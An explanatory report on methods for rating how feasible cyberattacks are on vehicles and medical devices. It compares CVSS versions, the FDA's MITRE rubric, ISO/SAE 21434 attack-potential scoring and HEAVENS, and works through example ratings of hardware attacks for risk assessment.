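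### What CVSS v4.0 changed

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists its five exploitability metrics. Version 4.0 splits the old attack complexity metric in two. Attack complexity now covers the defences an attacker has to get past, and attack requirements covers conditions in the target that the attack depends on, such as the timing of two processes. User interaction has three values instead of two: none, passive (the victim does something ordinary, like visiting a page) and active. The scope metric has been removed, and analysts now rate the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems.

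CVSS v4.0 no longer computes scores by multiplying weights. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that FIRST sorted the roughly 15 million possible combinations of metrics into 270 groups and asked experts to rank the groups. A calculator finds a vulnerability's group and looks up its score. This meets part of Spring's objection, because the scores now depend on experts' comparisons of whole groups of vulnerabilities instead of a product of invented ratios. The result is still a number from 0 to 10. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* describes an implementation by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University that produces only a category, such as "high" or "critical".

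Version 4.0 affects the vehicle method mainly because it has no E. A manufacturer with a version 4.0 vector could convert it to version 3.1, for instance by treating any attack requirement as high complexity and both kinds of user interaction as "required", but this loses distinctions that FIRST added in version 4.0. It could also devise its own table to convert the new metrics directly to a feasibility rating, but its ratings might not match anyone else's. The easiest option is to keep using version 3.1, as Breier and Hou did in 2026.

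Old versions of CVSS can stay in use for a long time. *STRIDE threat model-based framework for assessing the vulnerabilities of modern vehicles* (Abuabed, Alsadeh and Taweel, 2023) rates attacks on driver-assistance systems with metrics from version 2.0, which dates from 2007. So two suppliers that both report a feasibility rating "based on CVSS" may have used different metrics.

### A rubric for medical devices

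FIRST designed CVSS for office computers and servers, and analysts often struggle to apply it to a device attached to a patient. The FDA therefore paid MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to write more specific instructions. *Rubric for Applying CVSS to Medical Devices* (Coley and Chase, 2019) breaks each metric of version 3.0 into a sequence of questions. An analyst who doesn't know an answer marks it as unknown and uses the worst case.

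To rate the attack vector, the analyst first asks whether the attacker can use a network or other communication protocol. If the attacker can use an internet protocol, the vector is "network", even if only people inside the hospital can reach the device. Any other wireless link counts as "adjacent" if it reaches more than about ten feet. A shorter link counts as "local", on the presumption that someone so close to the patient has permission to be there. If the attacker can't use any protocol and has to touch the device, the vector is "physical".

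The ten-foot rule differs from FIRST's own definitions, which give Bluetooth as an example of an adjacent connection. Coley and Chase count ordinary Bluetooth as adjacent but Bluetooth Low Energy, which some implants use, as local. Under the formula, the change from adjacent to local lowers E only from 2.84 to 2.52, and the rating stays medium. If a manufacturer rated the same implant by attack vector alone, the change would lower the rating from medium to low.

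Many hospitals put their medical devices on a separate part of the network behind a firewall, but the working group that helped write Coley and Chase's rubric found no clear way to represent this in the attack vector. An analyst scoring the example pump would still choose "network". Some answers to the rubric's questions trigger a notice that the flaw might endanger patients and may need a safety analysis, but the notice does not change the score.

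### The evidence behind the FDA's decision

In October 2020, the FDA qualified the rubric as a Medical Device Development Tool. Chase and Coley write on the rubric's web page that qualification means the agency agrees, based on the evidence, that the tool produces plausible measurements in a specified use.

The evidence came from pilots with four manufacturers, according to the FDA's *MDDT Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification Decision*. Two made infusion pumps. The other two were there to test the rubric on a wider range of products, including insulin pumps, heart implants, scanners and dialysis machines. Together, the companies scored 14 vulnerabilities, seven real and seven theoretical.

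The FDA lists six real vulnerabilities that the companies rescored with the rubric. Three kept their severity ranking, two dropped a level and one rose from medium to high. For the one that rose, the rubric had led the team to consider damage that the outside researcher's report did not mention. The participants considered the new scores more accurate in every case, but they had just worked through the rubric, and there was no independent answer to check the scores against.

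MITRE also tested consistency. On three occasions, two teams from the same company scored the same vulnerability separately. Each time, they reached the same severity ranking and differed on one metric. For comparison, MITRE looked at how two public bodies, the NVD and ICS-CERT, had scored the same medical-device vulnerabilities. Their vectors were identical in only about 37 percent of cases and differed on one metric in another 26 percent.

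Three successes out of three is weak evidence that the rubric helps. The public bodies differed on at most one metric in about 63 percent of cases. If the rubric had no effect and the teams had the same 63 percent chance, they would succeed all three times in one trial out of four. The teams also had an advantage because colleagues at one company know the same things about the product. A fairer test would have had some teams score without the rubric. The figure of three out of six for unchanged rankings is just as uncertain, because the true proportion could be anywhere from about 12 to 88 percent. The table also gives the same vector a score of 9.9 in one row and 10 in another, so it has at least one misprint.

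The pilots still show that engineers at several companies could use the rubric and that it drew their attention to things they had missed, but they do not establish how much it improves agreement or whether companies that do not share information would agree. The FDA itself called the data "relatively 'thin'".

The FDA also limited the qualification's scope. Manufacturers may use the rubric to convey urgency quickly when they disclose a vulnerability in a device already on sale, and they should always publish the vector with the score. The FDA declined to qualify the rubric for applications to sell a new device. Some companies had been scoring each threat before and after adding a protective measure and presenting the drop as proof of good design. The FDA objected that a drop shows only that the measure is no worse than "doing nothing", and that it could distract reviewers from asking whether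 the whole design is secure enough. The FDA also excluded chained attacks, in which an attacker exploits several vulnerabilities one after another, because there is no accepted way to add up their scores.

### How far scorers agree

The 37 percent figure covers all eight metrics in the base score, whereas E uses only four. The two public bodies agreed on attack vector in 82 percent of cases, attack complexity in 76 percent, privileges in 80 percent and user interaction in 95 percent. They must therefore have agreed on all four in between 37 and 76 percent of cases. They disagreed more often about impact.

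Larger studies have found similar problems. Wunder and colleagues had 196 participants each score four vulnerability descriptions with CVSS version 3.1. One described a flaw in Google Chrome that attackers exploit through a malicious web page. About 70 percent of participants chose "network" as the attack vector, because the page arrives over the internet, and about 30 percent chose "local", because the code runs on the victim's machine. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 40 percent chose "network" and 60 percent "local". If Chrome were a vehicle component, its flaw would rate high or low by attack vector alone, depending on who scored it. With the formula it would rate medium or low, because the other three metrics reduce the effect of the disagreement.

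The researchers chose types of vulnerability that experts had described as contentious, so everyday scoring may be more consistent, but the types were also common. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their four cases again, and 68 percent of them changed the severity of at least one. In total, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings differed from the originals. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30 percent of participants had never read them.

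The newest and largest comparison is *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026), which compares the NVD's version 3.1 scores with those from the software companies, researchers and other bodies that register vulnerabilities. Of the 43,997 vulnerabilities that both sides had scored up to January 2025, 26,931 had different vectors and different scores. At most 39 percent therefore had identical vectors, which is close to what MITRE found in its much smaller set of medical devices.

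Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD, six of the other scoring bodies and seven further experts why scores differed. Some disagreements came from errors. Often the company knew its product, while the NVD's analyst had only a short description and assumed the worst. In other cases both sides were right, because a company that ships software with an extra protection switched on can reasonably give a lower score than one that does not. Some vulnerabilities also allow an easy attack and a hard one, and scorers rated different ones.

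Published scores may be wrong even when they agree. In one of the researchers' case studies, the NVD, Red Hat and Canonical all recorded that an attacker needed no privileges to exploit a flaw in runC, a program that runs software in isolated containers. Two analysts who had carried out the attack disagreed, because they had needed administrator rights inside the container.

Agreement appears to have improved since then. Before 2025, 48 percent of scoring bodies typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric, and between February 2025 and March 2026, 16 percent did. Descriptions became longer over this period, which may have helped. But for this comparison Zhang and colleagues counted a vulnerability as an agreement if the NVD had published no score for it. If the NVD scored fewer vulnerabilities after 2025, the measured disagreement would have fallen even without scorers becoming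 more consistent.

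## Ratings computed from the effort an attack demands

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 also describes a method that covers how skilled an attacker must be, how long the attack takes and what equipment it needs, which the exploitability metrics in CVSS do not. The analyst scores an attack on five kinds of effort and adds up the scores. The total is called the attack potential, and a higher total means a harder attack and therefore a lower feasibility rating.

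### From smart cards to cars

The method comes from the Common Criteria, an international scheme under which laboratories evaluate the security of products such as smart cards. Evaluators use ISO/IEC 18045 to score how much effort each attack they find requires. From these scores, they can state how strong an attacker the product resists, on a scale that starts at "basic".

EVITA, a research project on the security of in-car networks, adapted this scoring to vehicles in 2009. Its analysts draw an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the individual attacks that could help achieve it at the bottom. They rate the harm near the top of the tree and the effort each attack takes at the bottom, so one kind of harm can have several feasibility ratings. Abouelnaga and Jakobs (2023), in *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, give the example of an attacker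 who sends drivers false speed limits. The attacker could take over a roadside unit, impersonate the traffic authority or mislead the roadside equipment with faked traffic conditions. The harm is the same each time, but the feasibility ratings are 1, 2 and 5 out of 5 respectively, which give safety risks of R1, R2 and R5 on a scale from R0 to R7+.

The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 has the same four categories of harm as EVITA (safety, financial, operational and privacy), and its Annex G scores the same five factors.

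### The five factors

Breier and Hou list the points for each level. The explanations below come from *Industrial guideline for road vehicles cybersecurity engineering* (2026), which TTVMA, a Taiwanese association of vehicle manufacturers, wrote to help companies apply the standard.

| Factor | Level | Points | Meaning or example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day | 0 | Time to find the weakness, develop the attack and carry it out |
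| | Up to one week | 1 | |
| | Up to one month | 4 | |
| | Up to six months | 17 | |
| | More than six months | 19 | |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | Follows published instructions |
| | Proficient | 3 | Knows simple, popular attacks, such as adjusting a mileage counter |
| | Expert | 6 | Knows the underlying protocols, hardware and cryptography |
| | Multiple experts | 8 | Different steps need experts in different fields |
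| Knowledge of the target | Public | 0 | Product websites and internet forums |
| | Restricted | 3 | Design specifications that a manufacturer shares with suppliers |
| | Confidential | 7 | Source code that only certain teams can see |
| | Strictly confidential | 11 | Information known to a few individuals |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Access at any time, over a public network or as the car's owner |
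| | Easy | 1 | Remote access for a limited time, such as during Bluetooth pairing |
| | Moderate | 4 | Limited physical access, such as to the diagnostic port of an unlocked car |
| | Difficult | 10 | Access too poor for the attack to be practical |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 | A laptop, a diagnostic reader, a soldering iron |
| | Specialised | 4 | An advanced oscilloscope or a hardware debugger |
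| | Bespoke | 7 | Custom-made, restricted or very expensive tools, such as an electron microscope |
| | Multiple bespoke | 9 | Different steps need different bespoke tools |

The total determines the rating. Annex G uses the same boundaries as EVITA but merges EVITA's two easiest bands:

| Total | Attack potential in EVITA | Attack feasibility in Annex G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9 | Basic | High |
| 10 to 13 | Enhanced-basic | High |
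| 14 to 19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20 to 24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | Very low |

Published accounts differ on the points for "up to six months". Breier and Hou give 17, as do TTVMA and Xie and Wang (2026), in *Cybersecurity Threat Analysis and Risk Assessment for Intelligent Connected Vehicles*. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 10, but for EVITA's scale rather than Annex G. Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting, in *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, give 4 and cite a table "I.7" of the standard, possibly from a draft. The table above uses Breier and Hou's 17, which has the best support. A five-month attack that needs an expert but has no other obstacle totals 23 (low feasibility) with the 17-point figure, 16 (medium) with the 10-point figure and 10 (high) with the 4-point figure.

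The figure of 17 also creates a jump in the scores, because an attack that takes four weeks gets 4 points for time and one that takes five weeks gets 17. Of the 1,280 possible combinations of the five factors, 512 involve an attack that takes more than a month. Of those, 484 rate as very low and none as high. Real attacks are not spread evenly over the combinations, but an analyst who can't tell whether an attack would take four weeks or five may have no firm basis for the rating.

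### The mobile-network unit

Many cars have a unit that connects them to the mobile phone network. In an invented example, an attacker wants to plant code in this unit that will later send false braking commands to the rest of the car.

The attacker has to be an expert in such units (6 points) and needs three weeks to find a weakness and write the code (4). The work requires a design specification that the manufacturer shares only with its suppliers (3). The unit is exposed only while it downloads a software update, which is an easy window (1). To study how the unit works, the attacker uses a hardware debugger, which is specialised equipment (4). The attack potential is

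6 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 18

and the feasibility is medium.

If the specification leaked onto the internet, the total would fall to 15 but the rating would stay the same. If the attacker needed the unit's source code instead of the specification, the total would be 22 and the rating low. If the work took five weeks instead of three, the total would rise to 31 and the rating would drop two levels to very low.

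### Attacks with several steps

Most attack paths have several steps. Dantas, Nigam and Ruess (2020), in *Security Engineering for ISO 21434*, combine the steps by taking the most demanding value of each factor. Their example, adapted from a draft of the standard, is an attacker who switches off a car's headlamps at night. With the points from the published standard, it works out as follows:

| Step | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total |
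|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over the navigation unit through its mobile connection | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Send false signals from the navigation unit | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Have the car's gateway forward them to the headlamp switch | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Whole path | 4 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

The path has a higher total than any of its steps because the attacker has to meet the demands of all of them. Its total of 13 points is just low enough for its feasibility to be rated high.

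Taking the highest value works less well for time, because durations add up. The three steps take 14, 7 and 1 days, or 22 days in total, which is still within a month. If the first two steps took three weeks each, the attacker would need at least six weeks, which scores 17 points. The path would then total 26 (very low), but an analyst who used only the longest step would still get 13 (high).

The definitions of the expertise and equipment levels cover attack paths whose steps have different requirements. If the first step needs an expert in mobile networks and the second an expert in the car's internal network, the path needs "multiple experts", which raises its total to 15, which is medium. Specialised equipment counts as bespoke if different steps need clearly different test benches.

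EVITA's simpler rule gives the path the feasibility of its hardest step. Suppose that one step needs bespoke equipment and a month of work (11 points), and the next needs an expert with confidential information (13 points). Each step has high feasibility by the Annex G bands, so under EVITA's rule the path does too. The rule of Dantas and colleagues counts all four requirements, which gives a total of 24 points and low feasibility. EVITA's rule is more cautious, but it doesn't account for the possibility that an attacker who can manage either step alone may be unable to manage both.

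*Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) adds up the values of an attack's steps and caps the total at the top of the scale. In its example, an attacker who wants to guess a password has to obtain the password file, which takes 3 points of knowledge, and come across a password weak enough to guess, which takes 2. The total is 5, the maximum. With this method, an analyst can make an attack look harder just by describing one step as two.

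### Several paths to the same harm

An attacker with several ways to cause the same harm can choose the easiest. ISO/SAE 21434 therefore suggests giving a threat the rating of its most feasible attack path. Xie and Wang justify this by the principle of the weakest link.

TTVMA's guideline has an example in which an attacker floods a car's internal network to disable its automatic headlamp dimming. The effort required totals 20 through the navigation unit's mobile connection and 24 through a Bluetooth adapter plugged into the diagnostic port. Both totals give a low rating, so the threat is rated low. Making the mobile connection completely secure would not change the threat's rating, because the Bluetooth path would remain.

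Suppose that someone with moderate skill, a laptop and the restricted specification could plant the braking code through the diagnostic port of an unlocked car within a day. This path totals 0 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 0 = 10, which gives a rating of high. This path sets the rating for the whole threat, so no improvement to the mobile connection would lower that rating.

The mobile path still matters because an attacker in another country cannot reach the port. Breier and Hou propose a stricter test, under which one path makes another irrelevant only if it requires no more on any of the five factors and can cause at least the same damage. The port does not make the mobile path irrelevant, because it needs a moderate window of opportunity and the mobile attack needs only an easy one. An open debug port (a connection that engineers use to inspect a chip) may pass the test against an attack that works out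 the same secret key from the chip's power consumption. The manufacturer should close the debug port first and then rate the other path again, since it may now be the easiest.

### From feasibility to a risk value

The full procedure in ISO/SAE 21434, threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), ends in a risk value from 1 to 5. To find it, the analyst combines the feasibility rating with the impact. The standard's example matrix, which TTVMA reproduces, is:

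| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A major safety impact means severe or life-threatening injuries that the victim will probably survive. Suppose the manufacturer rates the impact of the false braking commands as major and has secured the diagnostic port. The feasibility is then medium, the rating for the mobile attack, and the risk value is 3.

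In TTVMA's sample policy, a company may accept a risk of 1 or 2 but has to avoid, reduce or share a risk of 3 or more. If the mobile attack required two more points of effort, its total would be 20, its feasibility would be low and its risk value would be 2, so the company could leave the unit as it is. The gap between a proficient attacker and an expert is more than two points, so one debatable judgement can determine whether the company has to act.

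### Finding an attack and repeating it

Smart-card evaluators score each attack twice, once for the effort of working it out and once for the effort of repeating it. According to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), they do this because organisations relying on a certificate need to know how much effort an attack would take once somebody has published a script for it. ISO/SAE 21434 does not make this distinction.

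ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the European rules. The first phase, identification, covers developing the attack and showing that it works. It produces step-by-step instructions. In the second phase, exploitation, a different attacker uses them on another card. ENISA calls this a worst case, because rival criminal groups may not share what they know. The points for time are:

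| Time needed | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Less than an hour | 0 | 0 |
| Less than a day | 1 | 3 |
| Less than a week | 2 | 4 |
| Less than a month | 3 | 6 |
| More than a month | 5 | 8 |

(Evaluators may give 6 and 10 points for more than four months if they have measurements to support the estimate.)

Time spent repeating an attack gets more points than the same time spent finding it because the attacker has to repeat the work on every card. An attack that takes three weeks to find and an afternoon to repeat gets 3 + 3 = 6 points for time. If repeating it also takes three weeks, it gets 3 + 6 = 9. Annex G would give both attacks 4 points. If the first attacker extracts a master key shared by all the cards, repeating the attack generally gets no points.

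Evaluators still add the scores for the two phases together. According to GlobalPlatform's *Attack Experts WG for CSVF* (2026), a card needs at least 16 points to count as resistant to basic attackers and 31 to count as resistant to those with high attack potential. A card could therefore score well mainly because the attack was hard to find, even if anyone could then repeat it. But the evaluation report gives the two scores separately, so a reader can see how much each phase contributed to the total.

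Breier and Hou give the example of an attack on a car that disturbs a chip with an electromagnetic pulse while the chip checks its software at start-up. The first attacker may need months to find the right position and timing. The points for time, expert skill and specialised equipment then total 17 + 6 + 4 = 27, and the feasibility is very low. Someone who follows the published procedure needs no more than a week, so the total is 1 + 6 + 4 = 11, and the feasibility is high. Because a car may be on the road for well over a decade, Breier and Hou recommend rating the attack for the follower unless there is evidence that each chip needs its own search.

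The mobile-network unit shows the same effect. With good published instructions, a proficient attacker might need only a day and no restricted documents. The window and equipment scores stay the same, so the total is 0 + 3 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 8, which makes the feasibility high and the risk value 4. Under Annex G, analysts score an attack against what experts know at the time, so they would give this one 18 until someone publishes the instructions.

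### HEAVENS and the case for leaving out time

HEAVENS is another vehicle method derived from ISO/IEC 18045, and several companies use it. It drops elapsed time and scores each of the other four factors on the same scale from 0 to 3. Lautenbach, Almgren and Olovsson (2021) write in *Proposing HEAVENS 2.0* that the method omits elapsed time because the other factors already imply how long an attack takes.

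Lautenbach and colleagues also revised the method to fit ISO/SAE 21434 and to fix problems users had reported. Newcomers often found it confusing that a low score meant a high threat, so in the new version more points mean an easier attack. Users had also argued at length about the window of opportunity, so they split it into two questions, how close the attacker must get and how long the target is exposed, and provided a table for combining the answers.

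With equal weights, the analyst adds up the four scores and divides by 12, the maximum. A result below 0.30 is very low, from 0.30 low, from 0.60 medium and from 0.80 high. For the mobile-network unit, the scores are 1 for an expert, 2 for restricted knowledge, 2 for specialised equipment and 2 for a target that is reachable from anywhere but only sporadically exposed. The result is 7/12, or 0.58, which is low, whereas Annex G gives medium. The risk value is still 3, because HEAVENS 2.0 has a stricter risk matrix, which gives a 3 for low feasibility and major impact and a 4 for medium feasibility and major impact. The standard requires only a value from 1 to 5 and lets companies choose how to calculate it, so a 3 from one supplier may not mean the same as a 3 from another.

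Leaving out time avoids the jump between four weeks and five. It is less clear whether the other factors imply time. Röttgermann and colleagues compared the original HEAVENS with attack potential for all 256 combinations of the four shared factors. The ratings agreed in 189 cases and never differed by more than one level. But attack potential also includes points for time, which they assumed were always half the sum of the points for the other four factors. The comparison therefore cannot test whether time depends on those factors.

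A counterexample is an attack that needs only time, such as leaving an ordinary laptop to try passwords for two months. The HEAVENS formula gives no points for time, so it rates this attack as easy as an attack can be. Annex G gives it 17 points, a medium rating.

### When one obstacle is enough

When analysts add up the points, they assume that an attacker who lacks one resource can make up for it with another. Confidential information and bespoke equipment, for example, count for 7 points each. The assumption is often reasonable, because an attacker without the design documents may be able to spend more time taking the product apart. It is less reasonable when the attack depends on something the attacker cannot get.

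Suppose an attacker wants to read a secret key from another person's car through an open debug port. The attack takes less than a day with standard tools and moderate skill, but the attacker has to remove the control unit and put it back without the owner noticing. Breier and Hou consider this rarely practical and rate the window of opportunity as difficult. The required skill adds 3 points, the window adds 10, and the other three factors add 0. The total is 13, so the attack's feasibility is rated high.

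Ten points may have suited EVITA's definition of this level, which was access for more than a month to more than 100 targets, a demanding but possible condition. But TTVMA defines it as access too poor to carry out the attack, and Xie and Wang put "difficult" and "none" on the same level. An attack with no opportunity can therefore get the highest feasibility rating.

Requiring strictly confidential knowledge adds 11 points, which by itself also leaves the rating at high. Only a duration of more than a month can lower the rating by itself, and even the maximum of 19 points lowers it only to medium.

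The Common Criteria partly solve this with a time entry called "not practical", which has no point value and covers attacks that would take too long to be of any use to the attacker. ENISA gives the example of a card that the issuer blocks within days of its loss. Spending a week extracting the card's individual key is pointless, but an attack that takes a year may be worthwhile if the card holds a key that the whole system shares. Annex G has no such entry. It assigns 11 points to a week's work by an expert with specialised equipment, which makes the attack's feasibility high whether or not the key still works by then.

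Adding up points can also underrate a practical attack, which is more dangerous than overrating a blocked one, because overrating mainly wastes money on unnecessary protection. Suppose an attack needs an expert (6), a month (4), the source code (7), brief access to an unlocked car (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 25, so the feasibility is very low, and with a major impact the risk value is 1. The debug-port attack, which hardly anyone could carry out unnoticed, would have a risk value of 4 for the same impact. But an engineer who used to work for the supplier may already have the expertise, the code and the tools, which the sum counts as three separate obstacles.

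A company can reduce both errors by recording the five scores alongside the total. It can then check each score against the attackers it is worried about, such as a thief, a workshop employee or a former engineer, to see whether any single demand of the attack would stop them.

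## How the three vehicle methods rate the same attack

In the invented example of the false braking commands, an attacker could plant the code over the car's mobile connection or through the diagnostic port of an unlocked car. The three methods in Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 disagree about which of these is the bigger problem. The mobile attack has a network vector, and its complexity is high because the attacker has to wait for a software update. Someone who plugs a laptop into the port has to touch the car, so that vector is physical. With a major impact, the ratings and risk values are:

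| Method | Mobile connection | Diagnostic port |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector alone | High, risk 4 | Very low, risk 1 |
| CVSS formula | Medium (E = 2.22), risk 3 | Very low (E = 0.91), risk 1 |
| Attack potential | Medium (18 points), risk 3 | High (10 points), risk 4 |

A company that acts on risk values of 3 or more would secure only the mobile connection under either of the first two methods. Under the attack potential method, it would have to secure both the port and the mobile connection, starting with the port.

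Analysts may not agree that the diagnostic port is a physical attack vector. *PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) counts an attack through it as local. This raises the exploitability value E from 0.91 to 2.52 and the rating under the CVSS formula from very low to medium.

### Why physical attacks always rate very low

Breier and Hou show that the CVSS formula puts a ceiling on every physical attack. The weight for physical contact is 0.20. The other three metrics contribute most when the attack works every time, needs no account and needs no help from anyone else, and their product is then 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.556. So for any physical attack

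E ≤ 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.556 ≈ 0.91

The very low band extends to an E of 1.05, which no physical attack can exceed. A typical attack on a chip, with high complexity and no other obstacle, has an E of 0.52. The method that uses only the attack vector also rates every physical attack very low, by definition.

In the standard's example matrix, a very low feasibility rating keeps the risk value at 2 or below. Suppose one car has an open debug port that exposes a key shared by every car of that model, and another keeps its key in a chip that a laboratory has tested for resistance to attack. If the impact is the same, both cars get the same risk value. In Breier and Hou's experience, 3 is a common threshold for further work, so many companies would accept the risk in both cars without doing any.

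The standard's example for cybersecurity assurance levels has a similar limit. These levels, from CAL1 to CAL4, set how rigorous the security work has to be, and the example derives them from the impact and the attack vector. A physical attack gets CAL1 if its impact is major and CAL2 if its impact is severe.

Giving a low weight to attacks that need physical contact makes less sense for a car than for a server in a locked room. Cars stand in the street, spend days in workshops and end up in scrapyards, where anyone can buy their control units. Oberti and colleagues argue that the ratings are nearly the wrong way round for engine control units. Many of these units cannot receive software over the air, so a remote attack is difficult, while the owner or a mechanic has unlimited time with the car and a port within reach of the driver's seat.

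### Four attacks on the hardware

To compare the methods, Breier and Hou rated four ways of attacking a control unit that has no special protection. They based the scores on published attacks:

- The attacker reads the memory through a debug or programming port that the manufacturer left open.
- The attacker briefly disturbs the chip's supply voltage (a "glitch") so that it skips the check that should refuse access.
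- The attacker measures the chip's power consumption while it encrypts data and works out the key from the measurements.
- The attacker fires an electromagnetic pulse at the chip while it checks whether its software is genuine.

All four are very low by attack vector alone and under the CVSS formula. Under attack potential, the rating depends on whether someone has already published the method and on who is using it:

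| Attack | First attacker, with own car or spare unit | Follower, with own car or spare unit | Follower in a workshop | Follower with no right to the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open debug port | High (4) | High (3) | High (7) | High (13) |
| Voltage glitch | Medium (14) | High (8) | High (12) | Medium (18) |
| Power analysis | Medium (14) | High (8) | High (12) | Medium (18) |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Very low (27) | High (11) | Medium (15) | Low (21) |

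The ratings conflict most clearly for an attack through the debug port, which is rated very low under two methods and high under the third, whoever the attacker is. The electromagnetic pulse attack can receive any of the four ratings under the attack potential method alone, so if its impact is major, its risk value can range from 1 to 4.

The chip is the same in all four columns, but publication alone lowers the electromagnetic attack's total by 16 points, and the attacker's access changes the total by up to 10. The medium band is 6 points wide and the low band is 5, so either change can move an attack past a whole band.

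Part of this spread is legitimate, because following published instructions is easier than inventing the attack, and an owner has more time than a stranger. It becomes a problem when a company records a rating of "low" without specifying which attacker and date it applies to. These differences don't justify the very low rating for an open debug port, since the attack potential method wouldn't give that rating for any attacker in the table.

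Breier and Hou assigned the scores by judgement, and they acknowledge that other analysts might choose different levels. The score of 27 also depends on the jump to 17 points for an attack that takes more than a month. But a hobbyist could afford the equipment for these attacks. Tools for a voltage glitch start at tens of dollars, and those for an electromagnetic pulse at a few hundred.

Breier and Hou also reviewed ten published attacks on car components from 2008 to 2025. All ten involved physical access to the hardware, so the two simpler methods would have rated them very low, with a risk value of 2 at most. In one attack, from 2016, researchers used standard programming tools to read master keys out of a control unit. They could then clone a driver's remote control after intercepting a single signal from it. They did the physical work on a unit in their own possession, but the result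 threatened other people's cars across a whole group of brands.

Cloning the remote is a separate radio attack, with an adjacent vector and a medium rating. But an analyst who rates it separately has to assume that the attacker already has the master key, and the very low rating was supposed to settle whether an attacker can get that key.

In seven of the ten cases, the researchers got in through a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function. Breier and Hou picked the cases by hand, and all were successful attacks, so the figure is weak evidence of how common each kind of attack is. It does suggest that manufacturers should check for open ports before they pay for laboratory tests of their encryption.

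### An earlier comparison of the three methods

S. Powley compared the three methods in 2020, using a draft of the standard. Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci report in *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* that Powley found them "neither equivalent nor interchangeable", so a company that picks the wrong one may make misinformed decisions about risk. Powley did not determine which method most closely reflects the real feasibility of attacks.

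The CVSS formula and the attack vector alone give the same rating for only 20 of the 48 combinations of CVSS metrics. Twelve of those 20 are the physical attacks, which both methods rate as very low. Among the other 36 combinations, the two methods agree on eight, while the formula gives a lower rating for 27 and a higher one only for the local attack with no obstacles. The ratings are at least two levels apart in 12 cases. Most of the differences arise because only the formula accounts for passwords and the need for a victim's help.

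An analyst cannot make a similar count for attack potential, because its five factors do not correspond to the CVSS metrics. To compare the two methods, the analyst has to rate actual attacks with both, as Breier and Hou did.

### Why analysts disagree about the window of opportunity

Companies that choose attack potential still have to agree on the scores. In *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment*, Greiner, Massierer and colleagues (2022) describe the first months of applying the standard at a tier 1 supplier, a company that sells parts directly to car manufacturers. They found limits to how realistic and consistent the feasibility ratings were. Breier and Hou report that Greiner and colleagues singled out the window of opportunity as a factor that analysts understand very differently, and that they proposed modified scales.

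An unlimited window of opportunity scores 0 points, whether the attacker is a stranger who can reach the car over the internet at any hour or an owner with the car in a garage. Breier and Hou summarise a related criticism from *WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025), that this factor does not separate remote attacks from physical ones. Some analysts may feel that the two should not get the same score, and adjust one of them.

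Analysts also have to decide which attacker's opportunity they are scoring. For an attack on a control unit, Breier and Hou give 0 points to the owner and to anyone who buys a spare unit of the same type, 4 to a workshop, and 10 to a stranger. If one analyst has a tuning enthusiast in mind and another a thief, their ratings can therefore differ by two levels, as with the electromagnetic pulse, even if they agree about everything else.

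An owner who disables a speed limiter or a safety monitor endangers others. Owners are easy to overlook as attackers because the standard rates harm to road users, and people seldom set out to harm themselves. If every car of a model contains the same key, an attacker can get it from a scrapyard unit without access to the victim's car, so the window of opportunity is unlimited even for a thief.

Splitting the factor in two, as HEAVENS 2.0 does, makes the disagreement easier to locate, but analysts still have to choose an attacker.

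### No credit for resistance without evidence

Breier and Hou propose fixed rules for these choices. Under these rules, analysts would rate hardware attacks by attack potential, since the other two methods do not distinguish between such attacks. They would normally rate each attack for a follower, and score the window of opportunity for the attacker with the widest access among those who could cause the harm.

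The most important rule is the no-credit rule, under which a component earns no points for its own resistance until the required evidence exists. An analyst cannot tell from a block diagram how long a glitch attack takes on a particular chip, so a very low rating amounts to a claim that the chip is resistant, whether or not anyone has checked. Until the evidence exists, the analyst uses the scores for a follower in the table of four attacks.

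The evidence required depends on the impact and on how far the damage spreads:

| Impact | Damage stays within the attacked unit | Damage reaches other units, or defeats a check that other protections rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | A recorded argument | A recorded argument |
| Moderate | A recorded argument | A documented evaluation |
| Major or severe | A documented evaluation | Test results |

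A documented evaluation is a summary from the supplier or a third party that covers the specific function in the configuration the car uses. Test results must come from hardware and software representative of production, and the company's own analysts must be able to review them. If someone has published an attack on the same family of components, the company needs test results even if it has a documented evaluation.

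Even a detailed description of the protective measure earns no credit. Breier and Hou describe two measures that seemed sound in theory. One cipher had a check that detects a single flipped bit, but a laser typically flips several neighbouring bits at once. Another design shuffled the order of its operations to hide them from power analysis, but the code that generated the shuffle revealed the order.

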